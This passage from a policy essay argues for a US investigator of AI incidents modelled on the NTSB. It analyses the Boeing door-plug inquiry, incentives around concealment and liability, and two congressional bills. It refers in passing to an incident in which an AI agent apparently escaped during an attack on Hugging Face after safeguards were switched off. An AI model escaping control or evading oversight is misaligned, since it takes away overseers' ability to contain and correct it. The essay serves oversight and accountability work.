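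Cruise already had a legal duty to report the crash, but its report was incomplete. A video exposed the omission because officials could compare it with the company's account, and Cruise probably took the matter seriously because it lost its permits. An AI developer's logs are the closest equivalent to that video. Regulators would need to know that the relevant logs existed and have the power to demand them. Even then, in most places they could not suspend a frontier developer's licence, because frontier developers do not need one.

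### How American transport investigators work

The usual model for an AI incident investigator is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency with around 400 staff. It investigates accidents but cannot regulate or fine airlines or manufacturers. One of its recent investigations began in January 2024, after a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 a few minutes after take-off from Portland, Oregon.

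The law requires the NTSB to investigate every civil aviation accident in the United States, and airlines must notify it of an accident immediately. Alaska Airlines and Boeing had no say in whether the agency investigated and could not limit it to seven questions.

The airline must then preserve the wreckage and all relevant records until investigators take charge of them. In Portland, some evidence was still lost because the cockpit voice recorder kept only the latest two hours of sound and recorded over the accident before anyone switched it off. Safety rules also have to ensure that there is evidence to preserve, and AI developers would likewise need to know beforehand which logs to keep and for how long.

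NTSB investigators can inspect records and facilities, subpoena documents, and question witnesses under oath. If a company refuses, they can ask a federal court to order it to comply. The NTSB soon established that four bolts were missing from the panel and that Boeing workers had removed and reinstalled it at the factory. It then wanted to know who had done the work. Two months after the accident, its chair complained to senators that Boeing still hadn't supplied the names of 25 people on the relevant team, and Boeing sent the list that same day. But Boeing could not find any record of the work and thought nobody had made one. The factory's security footage had since been overwritten, so a subpoena could not recover that either.

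Companies take part in NTSB investigations as "parties" because they know their own products best. Boeing's engineers could help establish the facts, but a party may not send lawyers or insurers, and it has no say in the NTSB's final analysis. A party can lose its privileges for disclosing information without permission. In June 2024 the NTSB cut off Boeing's access to investigative information after the company shared non-public details with journalists. OpenAI and METR had almost the opposite arrangement, since OpenAI controlled what METR could see and publish.

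The NTSB ends an investigation by publishing a report with the probable cause and its recommendations. In the Boeing case, it blamed the company for failing to give factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight. Nobody has to follow the recommendations, although the Secretary of Transportation must reply within 90 days to those addressed to the department.

Finally, federal law prevents anyone from using the board's report, including its opinion that Boeing was to blame, as evidence in a suit for damages. Victims may still use the factual findings of individual investigators and get documents from the company through discovery.

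### Candour and liability

Investigators want companies to be frank, but a frank company gives its victims material for a lawsuit. Suppose that after an accident a developer holds an internal memo that would add $50 million to the damages it has to pay. If it gives the memo to investigators who publish it, it loses $50 million. If it hides the memo, there is a 20% chance that the memo comes out anyway, and then the developer pays the damages plus a fine for concealment. Hiding the memo costs more on average only if

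0.2 × ($50 million + fine) > $50 million,

which means that the fine must exceed $200 million. Powers to compel evidence help by making concealment riskier. If subpoenas and interviews under oath raised the chance of discovery to 80%, any fine above $12.5 million would do.

Legislators could instead reduce what a developer loses by handing over evidence. Suppose investigators had to keep the memo from the victims, who still had a 20% chance of finding it themselves. Handing it over would then cost the developer an expected $10 million. Hiding it would cost the same $10 million plus a fifth of the fine, so even a small fine would make handing it over the less expensive choice. However, the victims' expected damages from the memo would fall from $50 million to $10 million.

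The NTSB's milder rule keeps the board's conclusions from the jury but lets victims read them, so they know which documents to ask for. The rule covers only suits for damages, so it does not prevent a regulator from punishing a breach. These limits make it a reasonable model for AI, where companies already face a growing number of lawsuits. Keeping investigators' findings secret would be less reasonable, since victims of an AI system often have little other evidence.

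People who report near misses can be offered more generous terms because nobody needs compensation. Since 1976, pilots have been able to report their mistakes confidentially to a programme run by NASA, the American space agency. If a pilot reports within ten days and the violation was inadvertent, the aviation regulator generally won't impose a penalty. The programme doesn't cover accidents or crimes. A similar programme could let an engineer at an AI company report that an agent had briefly escaped, without first having to decide whether she was a whistleblower.

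### Proposals for an AI investigator

The Institute for Law and AI, a research organisation, has proposed a federal investigator for AI incidents, and members of Congress have introduced two bills that would create something similar.

US Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act on 18 November 2026. It would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). According to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*, the board would look for the root causes of significant incidents and recommend improvements. It could not regulate or punish companies and would not decide whether anyone was legally at fault.

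The rules on the board's access to information matter more than its lack of enforcement authority. The NTSB can't punish anyone either, and airlines still take it seriously. But a board that could only request information would depend on developers' cooperation, as METR does. The bill also requires a majority vote of the board to begin an investigation, so members could decline to investigate an embarrassing case, whereas the NTSB must investigate air crashes.

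Senator Edward Markey, a Democrat, has proposed a rival board independent of CISA. The president would appoint its five members and the Senate would confirm them. ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe* reports that the board could subpoena evidence and would have to publish its findings. It would examine near misses as well as major attacks, and run a voluntary, anonymised reporting system for them. Of the two, Markey's board would be more like the NTSB.

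Both proposals are mainly about cyber incidents. Neither board could probably investigate a case in which someone used a chatbot's advice to make a pathogen. Both would also be unlikely to hear about a developer that had quietly skipped a safety test, since nothing would have happened to set off an inquiry.

### The case against a new agency

Many officials can already compel evidence, including the FTC, state attorneys general, the European Commission and the FBI, so a new board would repeat some of their questioning of the same engineers. But these bodies mostly look for violations, which gives a company a strong reason to say as little as possible, as California says OpenAI did when the state subpoenaed it. An investigator that assigned no blame might get more help from the company's engineers.

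A voluntary inquiry can also be quick. METR published its report about six weeks after the attack, while the NTSB took more than 17 months to finish the Boeing case. In that time, an AI developer might replace the model under investigation several times. But the NTSB published its preliminary finding about the missing bolts after a month, and an AI investigator could do the same. METR suggested a narrow first report followed by a longer investigation.

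The board would also need people able to do the work. CISA lost about a third of its staff in 2025. It has since added more than 200 people and expects to add over 400 more in the coming months, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences*. Few of them will have studied how training shapes a model's behaviour, and a weak agency's reports could be as useful to companies as a weak audit is. This is a stronger objection to housing the board in CISA than to creating one.

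Opponents can also cite the Cyber Safety Review Board, a group of officials and industry experts that the Biden administration set up in 2022. It had no subpoena power, but in 2024 it published a scathing report on how Chinese hackers had got into American officials' email through Microsoft, and the board's questions led Microsoft to correct a public statement about the cause. So a board can sometimes embarrass a large company without the power to compel it. But Microsoft had good reason to cooperate, because it sells a great deal of software to the government. The board was also easy to get rid of. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025, and four Democratic senators later asked the department to bring it back, as ExecutiveGov's *Senators Call for Reestablishment of Cyber Attack Investigation Group* reports.

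### What evidence would settle it

The best test would compare what a company volunteers about an incident with what it hands over when compelled. The Hugging Face attack may allow that comparison, because California's lawsuit and the European Commission's formal requests now cover some of the same events as the reports of August 2026. The Commission had already decided that the documents OpenAI volunteered were insufficient. That suggests compulsion was necessary, but officials may have asked for more than they needed.

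Researchers could draw up perhaps twenty factual questions now, before the court orders OpenAI to produce anything. When did an employee first see signs of the escape? Which safeguards had OpenAI switched off, and who approved it? Had similar behaviour appeared in training, and did anyone try to stop it? A panel would try to answer them from the voluntary reports, marking each answer as firm, doubtful or missing. Once the compelled evidence was available, a second panel would answer the same questions without seeing the first panel's work.

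The case for a new power to compel evidence would be strong if the second panel found that managers had received clear warnings that none of the August reports mentioned, and weak if it filled in a few dates but changed nothing about the cause or OpenAI's responsibility. If gaps remained even after the panel used that power, that would suggest a different remedy, such as a duty to keep better records.

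One incident would not be enough, particularly one in which the company was unusually open. The comparison should include incidents about which the developer published very little, and some that nobody sued over, because lawyers and regulators tend to pick cases that already look bad. It should also examine the harm that opponents of compulsion worry about, which is that if subpoenas became routine, engineers might write less down or stop talking to outside researchers, and an investigator could gain documents but understand less. The biggest practical obstacle is that OpenAI may settle with California or the court may seal the evidence, and then the public would never see the second set of answers.
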